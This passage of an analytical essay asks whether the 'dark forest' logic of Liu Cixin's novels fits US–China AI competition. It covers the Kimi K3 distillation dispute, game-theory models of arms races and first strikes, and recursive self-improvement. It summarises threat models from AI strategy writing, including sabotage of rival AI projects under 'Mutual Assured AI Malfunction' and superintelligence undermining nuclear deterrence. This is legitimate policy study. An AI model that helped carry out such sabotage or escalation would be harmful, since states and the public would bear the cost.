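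From these four elements Riley concludes that the incentives favour undermining a rival's ability to advance AI, as well as refusing to cooperate. He offers this as the counterpart of shooting first. His premises explain why a country would keep its best models to itself, but not why it would attack someone else's. *Dark Forest Theory* found the same gap in Luo Ji's reasoning, which justifies hiding much more easily than striking. To justify undermining a rival, Riley would also have to show that it works and that the rival can't respond effectively.

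### The Kimi K3 episode

Riley's evidence for undermining is the American response to Kimi K3, a model the Beijing company Moonshot AI had announced ten days earlier. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, that is, using its outputs to train K3. According to NDTV, he alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China.

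Riley mentions the accusations of distillation but does not claim that they are true. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable's outputs. Several researchers pointed out the lack of evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that the claims were "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*.

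There is some public evidence for distillation. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (The White House Accuses the Chinese Creators of the Most Powerful Open AI Model, Kimi K3) describes a screenshot in which K3 calls itself Claude. It also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. In February Anthropic had accused K3's developer, Moonshot, of using fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 did well on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind the best models in mathematics and in an independent British test of cyber skills. Such gaps could mean that K3 had learned from another model's answers.

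Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had denied the rumours the day before Kratsios spoke. Li Yutong (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Kimi K3 Takes Off, and Moonshot Answers the Controversy), reports that Huang attributed K3's improvement to a new architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 for other reasons, agreed that distillation could not explain its performance. ASCII's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留* (2026) (Did China's Kimi K3 Distil Fable?) also reports doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Fable on a large scale in the 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's.

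This evidence conflicts less than the quarrel suggests, though none of it settles whether Kratsios was right. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that other models' outputs matter most in post-training, the later stage that refines how a model does particular tasks. Pretraining, which builds its basic abilities, depends more on computing power. Moonshot could therefore have designed its own strong model and trained it on some of Claude's answers during post-training. A model that calls itself Claude has probably learned from text Claude wrote, but that text could have come from an older version of Claude or from the open web.

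The accusation supports Riley's argument about undermining only if it was false or a pretext. If Moonshot did what Kratsios alleged, the United States was objecting to the covert taking of its companies' technology, as it might under almost any theory of international relations. Business Today reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions the day before, but only if the government found distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft.

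Moonshot's actions the day after Riley published his essay also fit his theory badly. The company, which Washington accused of taking without permission, released K3's weights as promised, with a 47-page technical report. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, large companies that sell access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but most others, including Americans, can use K3 freely.

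American companies also disagreed about what to do. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* describes an open letter of 24 July that urged Washington not to impose sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. Its supporters reportedly grew from 25 companies to 50 within a day and included OpenAI and Google, though not Anthropic or Amazon. Ball, by contrast, had argued that open-weight models reduce the commercial returns to frontier research. Luo Ji can treat civilisations as points because distance hides their internal quarrels, but these American quarrels were public and affected which policies Washington could easily adopt.

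Later American policy supports Riley's argument better than the evidence he had in July did. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November extended chip controls to certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to China-based companies. Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule is plainly an attempt to slow a rival down, although some operators can apply to continue and officials will decide case by case.

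But slowing a rival down leaves it able to respond, a risk the hunters in Liu's forest avoid by destroying their rivals. VOA reports that Zhipu and DeepSeek, two other Chinese developers, have been working with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's own processors. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If it can, the restrictions will have delayed China temporarily but also reduced US leverage.

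### Riley's exception for consciousness

Riley's one exception to his pessimism is joint research into whether machines are conscious. He argues that dark forest reasoning applies only when there is something worth fighting over, and that no country would gain by being the first to establish that its AI was conscious in a way that made it a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally), because this would limit what the state could do with it. He therefore proposes an international effort to agree on how to measure consciousness and what to do when a machine passes some threshold.

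Riley's models are CERN and ITER. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, whose founding document excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. ITER is a fusion project that includes China, the United States and Russia. CERN fits the argument well, but ITER does not, because its purpose is better energy, which is about as useful as anything a state could want. If rivals can cooperate on fusion, usefulness alone does not prevent cooperation, and Riley has less reason to be pessimistic about the rest of AI.

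If consciousness is purely a liability, nobody will race to discover it, but a government may also have good reason not to look for it, or to deny what it finds. Riley acknowledges this problem and answers that people built human rights institutions even though some countries were bound to violate them. That is a fair reason to think the effort is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the incentives favour it. He also says that changes that might make a machine a candidate for consciousness, such as better abstraction, could be valuable in themselves. Researchers might then find it hard to study consciousness together without sharing some of the capabilities that, on his theory, states want to keep to themselves.

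Even a successful programme would not change the competition over chips and models. It would probably build trust mainly by giving scientists in both countries a reason to keep meeting.

### Racing, deterring and building trust

Similar phrases are also used for subjects other than US–China AI rivalry. Writers describe the internet as a dark forest when people retreat from public platforms into private groups to avoid trolls and advertisers. Nuclear strategists write of a "three-body problem" among the United States, Russia and China because three powers are harder to balance than two. The term comes from the physics problem that also gave Liu's first novel its title. Bogna Konior's *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence* is about intelligence that conceals itself. e-flux quotes her as reversing the old puzzle of why the universe is silent to ask why anyone would shout.

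In the debate about China, few English-language writers seem to apply the dark forest to AI as directly as Riley does. Some use the trilogy for other purposes. Callahan (2023), in *China's Global Strategy as Science Fiction*, recommends Liu's novels as a guide to what China wants, because Xi Jinping's restrictions on independent thought have made speeches, surveys and interviews less informative. This is a risky way to deal with the secrecy that Lee complains of, because a novelist's imagined universe is poor evidence of a government's plans, and readers who treat it as evidence may come to suspect China of thinking like Luo Ji. The collection *The Three-Body Problem and International Relations* (2026), from the University of Florida Press, uses the novels to teach subjects such as deterrence, game theory and colonialism, and the publisher's description does not mention AI. The economics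 writer Noah Smith rejects the theory even for outer space in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (2024).

Several arguments about AI resemble Luo Ji's, however, and they lead to different policies. The bleakest appears in another Lowy Institute article, on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the limits of nuclear deterrence. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. Each then has an incentive to pre-empt its rival by launching an unfinished system. Luo Ji's hunter can fire and remain safely hidden, but a government that rushes out an unsafe AI may be destroyed along with its enemy. Each would therefore benefit from convincing the other that it need not hurry. The argument also assumes that the winner gains a nearly unlimited advantage and the loser is finished, and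 anyone who doubts this has much less reason to race.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from a similar fear but propose deterrence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field. They could use cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on the computers and power supplies needed for training. MAIM resembles the undermining Riley describes, but it threatens only states that try to build superintelligence, whereas Riley expects states to hinder each other at every significant step. MAIM is closer to Luo Ji's bargain with the Trisolarans than to the dark forest, because each side must know roughly what the other is doing and must believe the threat.

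Babic and Wong (2026) are among the writers who recommend building trust. In an essay for Fortune, they prefer the metaphor of a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they work together and settle for less if they doubt each other. They want the United States and China to stop trying to win no matter the consequences and to look for common ground with friends and rivals alike. They also point out that Saudi Arabia, France, Israel and India have ambitions in AI, so the race involves more than the two largest powers.

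In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes the distrust as given and argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Lee would probably agree that the distrust will last. But Xiao asks the two governments only to find particular measures that both prefer to an unrestrained race, not to trust each other in general.

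## When does mutual suspicion lead rational players to race or strike?

How much trust Washington and Beijing need to agree on the measures Xiao wants depends on what each would lose if its trust were misplaced. Game theorists, who have studied such problems since the 1950s, have shown that fear alone can make rational players race, or even attack, when both would rather do neither. But suspicion has this effect only under certain conditions, some of which the players can change.

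### Schelling's burglar and Jervis's spiral

In 1960, nearly 50 years before Liu published *The Dark Forest*, the American economist Thomas Schelling described something very like the chain of suspicion. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) quotes the passage. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on, so either may fire first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

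The householder and the burglar belong to one species, probably share a language and stand a few feet apart. By Luo Ji's account of human beings, communication should end their suspicion after one or two links in the chain. But they may not have time to communicate, since whoever waits for reassurance may be killed before it comes. Closeness and a common culture therefore help less when an attack would be quick and decisive. In Schelling's formal version, the fear begins with the risk that either side will attack because of a false alarm. Each side knows the other may make this mistake, which makes both more willing to attack.

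In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt, or assurance game, to discuss the security dilemma. In this game, each state would like nobody to arm but will arm if it expects the other to. Jervis thought that the dilemma turns into a spiral of arming partly because leaders do not understand it. Baliga and Sjöström point out that without such misunderstanding, it is hard to see why rational leaders who both know they are in an assurance game could not simply refrain from arming. Jervis also argued that in 1914 each continental power believed striking first would bring a major military advantage, so even a country that preferred peace was under great pressure to attack.

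Dyson (2019) compared Liu's cosmic sociology in detail with Kenneth Waltz's neorealism, which shares its premises about survival and uncertainty. Whether players who accept these premises race or strike also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely each player thinks the other is to hold back.

### How much confidence restraint needs

Suppose that two governments must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for some new capability or to hold back. Each values the possible outcomes as follows:

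| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Each government likes mutual restraint best, so this is an assurance game. Let q be the probability that the other restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is the better choice only if

4q > 2 + q, that is, if q > 2/3.

A government that is 60 per cent confident that the other will hold back should therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither raced, because it gets 0 if it holds back and the other races. If that outcome meant destruction, and the government valued it at −100, it would need to be more than 99 per cent confident before holding back. The dark forest argument gets much of its force from stakes like these and rather little from unusually deep suspicion.

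Suppose that each government can detect the other's racing in time to respond. The racer gains less from its head start, so racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 3. The government that held back loses less because it can start catching up early, so it gets 1.5 instead of 0. Restraint is now worth 1.5 + 2.5q and racing 2 + 0.5q, so restraint is better whenever q exceeds 1/4. Each government needs less trust to hold back, even though neither trusts the other more than before. A government that thinks the other will probably race may still do better by holding back.

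In this example, detection helps mostly by protecting the government that restrains itself. If it only reduced that government's loss, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. If it only reduced the racer's gain, the threshold would fall no lower than 4/7.

This changes if the prize for racing alone rises to 5. Each government then does better by racing whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which no degree of trust makes restraint the better choice. The same detection payoffs, 2.5 and 1.5, would restore the threshold of 1/4, but detection would now have to halve the value of racing alone. Softening the loss would not be enough by itself, because racing alone must also become worth less than mutual restraint. Whether real verification tools can do this is a separate, largely technical question.

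### How restraint unravels

So far q has been a fixed number. In fact each government knows that the other is making the same calculation, and that the other's restraint depends on its confidence in turn. This is where the regress of doubts can do real damage. Suppose that leaders differ in how much confidence they need, that nobody can tell which kind of leader is in charge on the other side, and that everyone knows the proportions:

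| Share of leaders | Confidence in the other's restraint they need | Confidence left once they race |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No amount is enough | 90% |
| 15% | Over 90% | 75% |
| 20% | Over 75% | 55% |
| 55% | 60% | 0 |

The first group always races, so nobody can be more than 90 per cent confident that the other will hold back. The second group needs more confidence than that, so it races too, and the limit falls to 75 per cent. The third group then races as well, which lowers the limit to 55 per cent, just short of the 60 per cent that the largest group needs. Everybody therefore races without having reasoned badly, although nine leaders in ten would have preferred mutual restraint.

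The outcome is sensitive to how much confidence each group needs. If the second group needed only 85 per cent, the unravelling would never start, and 90 per cent of leaders would hold back. If the largest group needed only 50 per cent, the unravelling would stop with 55 per cent still holding back. The number of leaders who always race matters less than the number who would start racing if their forecast worsened slightly. The popular version of the chain of suspicion leaves this out because it assumes that every doubt passes in full to the next link.

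Baliga and Sjöström turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. In their model two governments decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get zero. Building has a cost, c, that only the government itself knows, and it may be moral or political as well as financial. A government that builds while the other does not gains a small advantage, μ. One that fails to build while the other does suffers a large loss, d. If p is the probability that the other builds, building is worthwhile when

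c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

A government whose cost is below μ builds whatever it expects. If μ is small, such governments are very rare.

The outcome depends on how common the *nearly* committed governments are. Let F(c) be the share of governments whose cost is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" is that F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost. This means that a government with any given cost faces enough danger from governments with costs no higher than its own to make building worthwhile. If this condition holds and μ is above zero, the model has only one equilibrium (a set of choices in which each player does the best it can, given what the other does). In it, every government builds, however small the chance that either player is a committed racer.

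Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of building is spread evenly across governments from 0 to 100, with μ at 1 and d at 120. One government in a hundred then always builds. That 1 per cent risk makes building worthwhile for any government with a cost below about 2.2, so the share that builds rises to 2.2 per cent. The higher risk raises the share to 3.6 per cent, then 5.3 per cent, and after seventeen rounds of this reasoning every government builds. Real leaders presumably do not work through seventeen rounds, but they may reach the same decision by assuming the worst.

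The theorem has limits. If one government in a hundred always builds and all the others have costs above 50, a 1 per cent risk is not enough to make any of them build, and restraint can survive. The unravelling also requires considerable uncertainty. The multiplier condition fails when each government can place the other's cost within a narrow band above μ, with only a small chance of error. Fear cannot spread in this way if one government's preferences are common knowledge. One of the two governments may therefore be able to prevent the unravelling by making its preferences fully known, provided they are peaceful.

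### What talk can do

Game theorists call an agreement that nobody can enforce cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort to send and bind nobody. Such talk seems likely to be useless in an arms race, because every government, however aggressive, wants its rival not to arm. Every government therefore has a reason to call itself peaceful, so the claim carries no information. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when the multiplier condition holds, an arms race is certain even if the tougher governments admit to being tough and the rest say they are peaceful.

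They find a less obvious arrangement that works, involving three kinds of government. "Very tough" governments have the lowest costs and want to arm in almost any case. "Normal" ones have high costs and want to arm only if they are nearly sure that the other will. "Fairly tough" ones want above all to do whatever the other does. The very tough and normal governments both send a conciliatory message, Dove, while the fairly tough send an aggressive one, Hawk.

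When two Hawks meet, neither arms, since each has shown that it is willing to match the other's restraint. A Hawk and a Dove both arm. When two Doves meet, the normal players do not arm and the very tough ones do. Fairly tough players accept more arms races in exchange for knowing what the other player will do. Very tough players keep posing as Doves because it lets them arm against opponents who have not armed.

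This works because the fairly tough leaders leave the group that claims to be peaceful. Fear would otherwise spread through them because they are close to racing. In the earlier example, suppose that the groups needing over 90 and over 75 per cent confidence both identified themselves as Hawks. (Whether they would have reason to depends on payoffs that the example leaves out.) Of every 65 leaders left, 55 would restrain themselves if they trusted one another. That is about 85 per cent, well above the 60 per cent they need. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, when committed racers are rare enough, this kind of talk reduces the probability of an arms race from one to nearly zero.

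Even with talk, a normal government sometimes trusts a very tough one and ends up as the only side without the new weapons. Baliga and Sjöström show that no arrangement of cheap talk can avoid this unless it makes an arms race certain, because a government committed to racing will never reveal itself. The model also does not guarantee the good result. The players can always ignore each other's messages, and in another equilibrium with talk, both hold back only about half the time.

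Baliga and Sjöström also identify cases where talk cannot help. It is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player already knows that the other wants to arm regardless. It does not prevent Schelling's false alarms, which come from faulty warning rather than doubt about motives. And if striking first brings a large advantage, a player may want to strike even when it expects the other to stay peaceful. They regard this as a deterrence problem, which requires threats more than reassurance.

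Baliga and Sjöström cite historical cases with mixed outcomes. In 1912 Britain tried friendly talks to prevent a battleship race, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but the Germans took a hard line and the race went ahead. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord that he did not intend to keep, limiting his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. The test ban treaty of 1963 may have been sincere on both sides. Ronald Reagan denounced the Soviet Union before he concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the model's types more than they test the model, since one can usually tell a sincere Dove from an insincere one only afterwards.

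### Models of the dark forest itself

The players in Baliga and Sjöström's model understand what Hawk and Dove mean. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, doubt that two civilisations in space could reach even that much shared understanding. They draw on a view in the philosophy of language that an utterance gets its meaning from its use in a context. People can learn a wholly unknown language only by interacting with its speakers and watching what they do as they speak. An exchange of radio signals over many years provides no such context. The two civilisations would then have no way to reassure each other, and might fall into what they call a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks for fear of being attacked.

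Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis expect fear to push the players towards the "risk-dominant" strategy. In a symmetrical game like the one above, this is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either strategy. Without detection, racing is risk-dominant because it is worth 2.5 at those odds and restraint is worth 2. With detection, restraint becomes risk-dominant because it is worth 2.75 and racing is worth 2.25. Their argument therefore depends on misplaced trust causing a large loss, as well as on a failure of translation. Two civilisations that could not understand each other's messages would still have little reason to attack if neither could do the other much harm.

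Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, come closest to testing the chain of suspicion directly. They simulated two civilisations whose technology grows at different speeds. On its turn, a civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing, and an attack instantly destroys a weaker target within range. Being destroyed scores −1. A "selfish" civilisation incurs no penalty for attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one incurs a penalty of 0.1, mostly for moral reasons. The simulation also varies how deeply each civilisation reasons about the other's thinking. At level 1, it assumes the other acts at random. At level 2, it assumes the other is a level 1 reasoner with its own beliefs.

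Kuusela and Roy then gave the stronger civilisation some reason to think the weaker one would overtake it. Strong selfish civilisations always attacked. When both civilisations were weakly universalist, and knew this about each other, the result depended on their level of reasoning. At level 1, strong civilisations attacked more often when they were surer of being overtaken. At level 2, they never attacked, because they could see that the other civilisation would have nothing to gain from attacking them.

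Behaviour changed when each civilisation thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the other was selfish. Strong level 2 civilisations that were fairly sure of being overtaken now struck first up to about 23 per cent of the time, although both sides were in fact weakly universalist. Weak civilisations had almost never hidden before, but now hid in roughly 30 to 50 per cent of cases. The margin of error on the strike rate was nearly 25 percentage points either way, so the simulation is much better evidence that such strikes can happen than of how often they do.

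These results fit the paper's title less well than one might expect. Among universalists who knew each other's intentions, thinking one step further about the other side ended the attacks. Uncertainty about intentions brought some of them back, but Kuusela and Roy did not run level 1 civilisations under that uncertainty, so they cannot show that deeper reasoning made matters worse. They also stop at level 2, some way short of an endless regress. The simulation does support the narrower claim that doubt about a neighbour's motives becomes dangerous when the neighbour is rising fast and the chance to strike may soon be gone. This combines the chain of suspicion with something like the technological explosion.

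### Unseen third parties

The models so far have two players, or two at a time. Luo Ji's forest has many hunters, and a strike may reveal the striker's location to the others. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, drew on the Cold War to describe the risks of striking first. Interstellar distances are so great that the target may have become the stronger party by the time the attack arrives. Survivors may want revenge, and civilisations unknown to the attacker may see what happened and turn against it. Kuusela and Roy set these difficulties aside by assuming that attacks are instant and always destroy a weaker target, so striking first is much less risky in their model than in Korhonen's account.

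*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues for optimism about first contact. If humanity found one civilisation nearby, this would suggest that many others exist unseen. Something must then be keeping them from attacking. If both parties to a first contact reasoned this way, neither would expect an attack, so neither would strike first out of suspicion. But the paper leaves open what the restraining mechanism might be. The unseen civilisations may have left humanity alone only because they have not noticed it, in which case humanity's survival so far is little evidence of what they would do after contact.

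Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, analyse the novels using several games, including ones about survival, deterrence and first contact. They also apply the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if someone acts, but each player would rather someone else did it. If destroying a newcomer makes every hunter safer, each may wait for another to do it. The novels avoid this problem by making strikes casual and easy.

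The most general treatment is *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a preprint by Harvey Dam of the University of Utah. Dam examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike a civilisation one has just located, and found that ten assume a known set of players throughout. The *Dark Forest Theory* essay does so only partly, because its theorem takes the players as known but its author also proves that a striker does worse the more third parties may see the strike. The ten include Kwan Hong Tan's September 2026 preprint on the exact conditions for hiding, striking first and making credible contact. In a second preprint, Tan simulates civilisations that come and go, with observers who become more hostile after an attack. According to Dam, Tan imposes this hostility as a rule, and the attackers consider only their target. They presumably strike more readily than if they foresaw the observers'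 reaction.

Dam assumes that no civilisation can ever be sure its list of neighbours is complete. In the main example, a civilisation has located a known aggressor and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any step without an attack. The aggressor will attack in every step after the first, and its attacks succeed 99 per cent of the time. The civilisation's own strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time. Assuming no third party acts, a civilisation that strikes can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the three steps, compared with 1.91 if it neither strikes nor collaborates.

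Someone unseen may act, however, by attacking the civilisation, helping it or striking the aggressor. At worst for the case for striking, this could put doing neither ahead by almost 0.9. Dam shows that striking remains the better choice under every belief about what the unseen party would do, as long as the probability that it acts at all is no more than

0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) ≈ 0.445.

Above that level, another course is better than striking under at least one belief about the unseen party. The threshold falls to 0.398 with six later steps instead of the example's two, and to 0.039 with two hundred. So even certainty that the other side is an aggressor is not enough to justify striking once unseen parties are likely enough to act.

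This does not prove that striking is wrong. The thresholds come from the most awkward case Dam's assumptions permit. In that case, an unseen party destroys the aggressor of its own accord, then protects the civilisation if it held back or attacks it if it struck. A civilisation might reasonably think this far-fetched. Dam also applies the same test to arguments for collaborating or doing nothing, and does not recommend any course of action. The result does not apply where every alternative to striking is known to be fatal.

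Different assumptions shift the balance somewhat. If unseen parties never help, the three thresholds for striking rise only to about 0.47. For a civilisation with a reliable partner, however, the threshold for collaborating, rather than neither striking nor collaborating, rises from 0.459 to 0.85 over sixty later steps. If any unseen party is so far away that its response takes five steps to arrive, the threshold for striking over six later steps rises from 0.398 to 0.768.

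In one unusual case, a strike protects the striker from other attackers. The strike reveals the striker to a weak attacker, whose attack makes a strong attacker less sure that anything will be left to destroy, so the strong attacker chooses another target. In Dam's example, the striker can expect to still exist at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had neither struck nor revealed itself.

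### Two states that know each other

Except for Baliga and Sjöström, these writers describe civilisations in space or agents in general. So the following judgements are inferences about which of their results apply to two states with a long history of contact.

The payoff thresholds and the unravelling argument apply most directly to the US–China rivalry, because neither requires the players to be strangers. Unravelling should be less likely between governments that know each other, because each is less uncertain about what the other would gain or lose by racing. A new technology can increase that uncertainty again if neither government knows how much a lead would be worth. Familiarity also doesn't help when a government has correctly learned that its rival is committed to racing. Jersey Lee claims that Beijing and Washington understand each other and still distrust each other. If that extends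 to AI, cheap talk would help little, and the remedy would have to come from changing the payoffs.

The translation problem in Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis does not apply to states, which can learn each other's languages and watch each other act. Kuusela and Roy's finding applies in part. A leading state that expects a rival to overtake it, and is unsure what the rival will do then, has a motive to act early. But their attacker destroys a weaker target at once and faces no retaliation. If the target could retaliate, the same motive seems more likely to lead to racing or obstruction than to an outright attack.

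The arguments about unseen civilisations apply least to rivalry between states. Governments know which other governments exist, so Jebari and Asker's inference from many hidden civilisations has no counterpart, and Dam's strict result does not apply to a contest among states alone. Knowing the other players need not make striking more attractive. In Dam's account, the choice then depends on the facts about those players, which on Earth include the target's means of retaliation and the likely response of its allies. A government can estimate many of these dangers before it acts, whereas Korhonen's attacker has to guess at them.

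## Do the conditions of the dark forest hold between the United States and China?

Most of the conditions that make Liu's universe dangerous do not hold between the United States and China. The two countries can see and talk to each other, they trade, they expect to keep dealing with each other, and neither could destroy the other without risking nuclear retaliation. The technological explosion has a closer counterpart, because AI that improves AI might put one country too far ahead for the other to catch up.

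| Premise | What the novel assumes | What is true of the two countries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Civilisations can hide, and discovery is dangerous. | Each knows where the other is and can watch its data centres, but sees less of its unpublished research. | Mostly fails |
| Communication | Messages take years, and strangers cannot judge them. | They talk directly and understand each other's languages and politics. | Fails |
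| Interdependence | Civilisations do not trade, and one's growth leaves less for the rest. | They trade, though both are trying to depend on each other less. | Fails, but less clearly than before |
| Repeated dealings | First contact may also be the last. | They have dealt with each other for decades and expect to continue. | Fails, unless one gains a decisive lead |
| Disarming first strike | A strike is easy, usually works and brings no reply. | Both have nuclear weapons. Their AI projects are much easier to damage. | Fails for the countries, partly holds for AI projects |
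| Leap beyond reach | A weak civilisation may overtake a strong one before it can react. | AI might let the leader pull away suddenly, but nobody has shown that it will. | Uncertain, and the closest match |

### What the two countries can see, say and lose

Luo Ji's hunters survive by hiding, but neither country can hide. Each can conceal only its progress in AI research, and even that may be difficult. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a rival could detect a project large enough to build superintelligence by monitoring its energy use, supply chains and researchers. But each country seems to find the other's research advances harder to observe than its computing hardware. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold recalls that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise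 at R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

The two governments can also exchange messages in minutes, which removes the obstacle that Luo Ji blames for the chain of suspicion. But Jersey Lee may be right that the governments understand each other well and still distrust each other.

Trade gives each country something to lose in a conflict and a way to pressure the other without force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, while restricting other chips, and that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. A war there would disrupt that supply, which is a reason to avoid one, but Taiwan's disputed status is also one of the most likely causes of a war. Rendall and colleagues expect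 an AI race to make any crisis over the island more dangerous.

Governments that expect to deal with each other again have a reason to keep their word, since breaking it makes the next bargain harder. A decisive lead in AI could remove that reason, so repeated dealings reduce suspicion only while neither side expects the other to gain such a lead. Oscar Delaney of IAPS, a think tank, doubts that the United States could bind itself in advance not to use a decisive lead to overthrow the Chinese government, because international pressure would no longer restrain it. He suggests that the United States might build the promise into its AI, instructing it not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create an AI without this safeguard. But he thinks that Washington may not want to restrict itself that much.

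### Could one country disarm the other?

A disarming strike on the United States or China would have to destroy or disable nearly all of the target's nuclear weapons before it could launch them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that advanced AI might make such a strike possible, for example by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by enabling missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

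Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to do this before its rivals noticed and intervened. A state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks so that hackers cannot reach them. Swarms of tiny drones might block some missile launchers with small explosions, but they would probably miss others, and the attacker could still face dozens of warheads. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, also expects countermeasures to defeat such attacks, even if a superintelligence planned them. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons. The additional strategic weapons should make a disarming strike harder, though the "more usable" tactical weapons that Kimball also mentions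 could make a limited nuclear war easier to start.

Whether nuclear deterrence survives advances in AI matters for the AI race as well as for war. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that if deterrence lasts, firm limits will remain on what any state can impose on a nuclear-armed rival, but that if AI undermines it, the leading state could dominate the others. Experts have not settled which is more likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AI as capable as people would transform the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive weapons available to more people.

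Rendall and colleagues point out that even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government that wrongly believes its weapons are vulnerable might be quick to fire in a crisis.

### A leap beyond reach

In *The Dark Forest*, the strong fear the weak because a technological explosion could let the weak overtake them. In AI, few people expect a backward country to overtake the leaders in one jump, but many worry that the leader will pull too far ahead for anyone to catch. The country that is behind then has the best reason to strike early. But it also has fewer chips and weaker models, so it probably has less chance of striking successfully than one of Luo Ji's advanced hunters would.

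The leap would come from recursive self-improvement. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a version they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large population of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, it would fit a decade of progress into a year.

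Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for several things, some of which already exist. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists whenever a technology's output today helps produce its output tomorrow, which is true of most technologies and has long been true of AI. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and the computing power used for training.

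Full automation of AI research would not guarantee that progress accelerates by itself. If each improvement makes AI researchers 10 per cent more productive but the next one takes 20 per cent more work to find, each takes about 9 per cent longer than the one before, and progress slows unless somebody adds more chips. If the next improvement takes only 5 per cent more work, each takes about 5 per cent less time than the one before, and progress accelerates without more chips.

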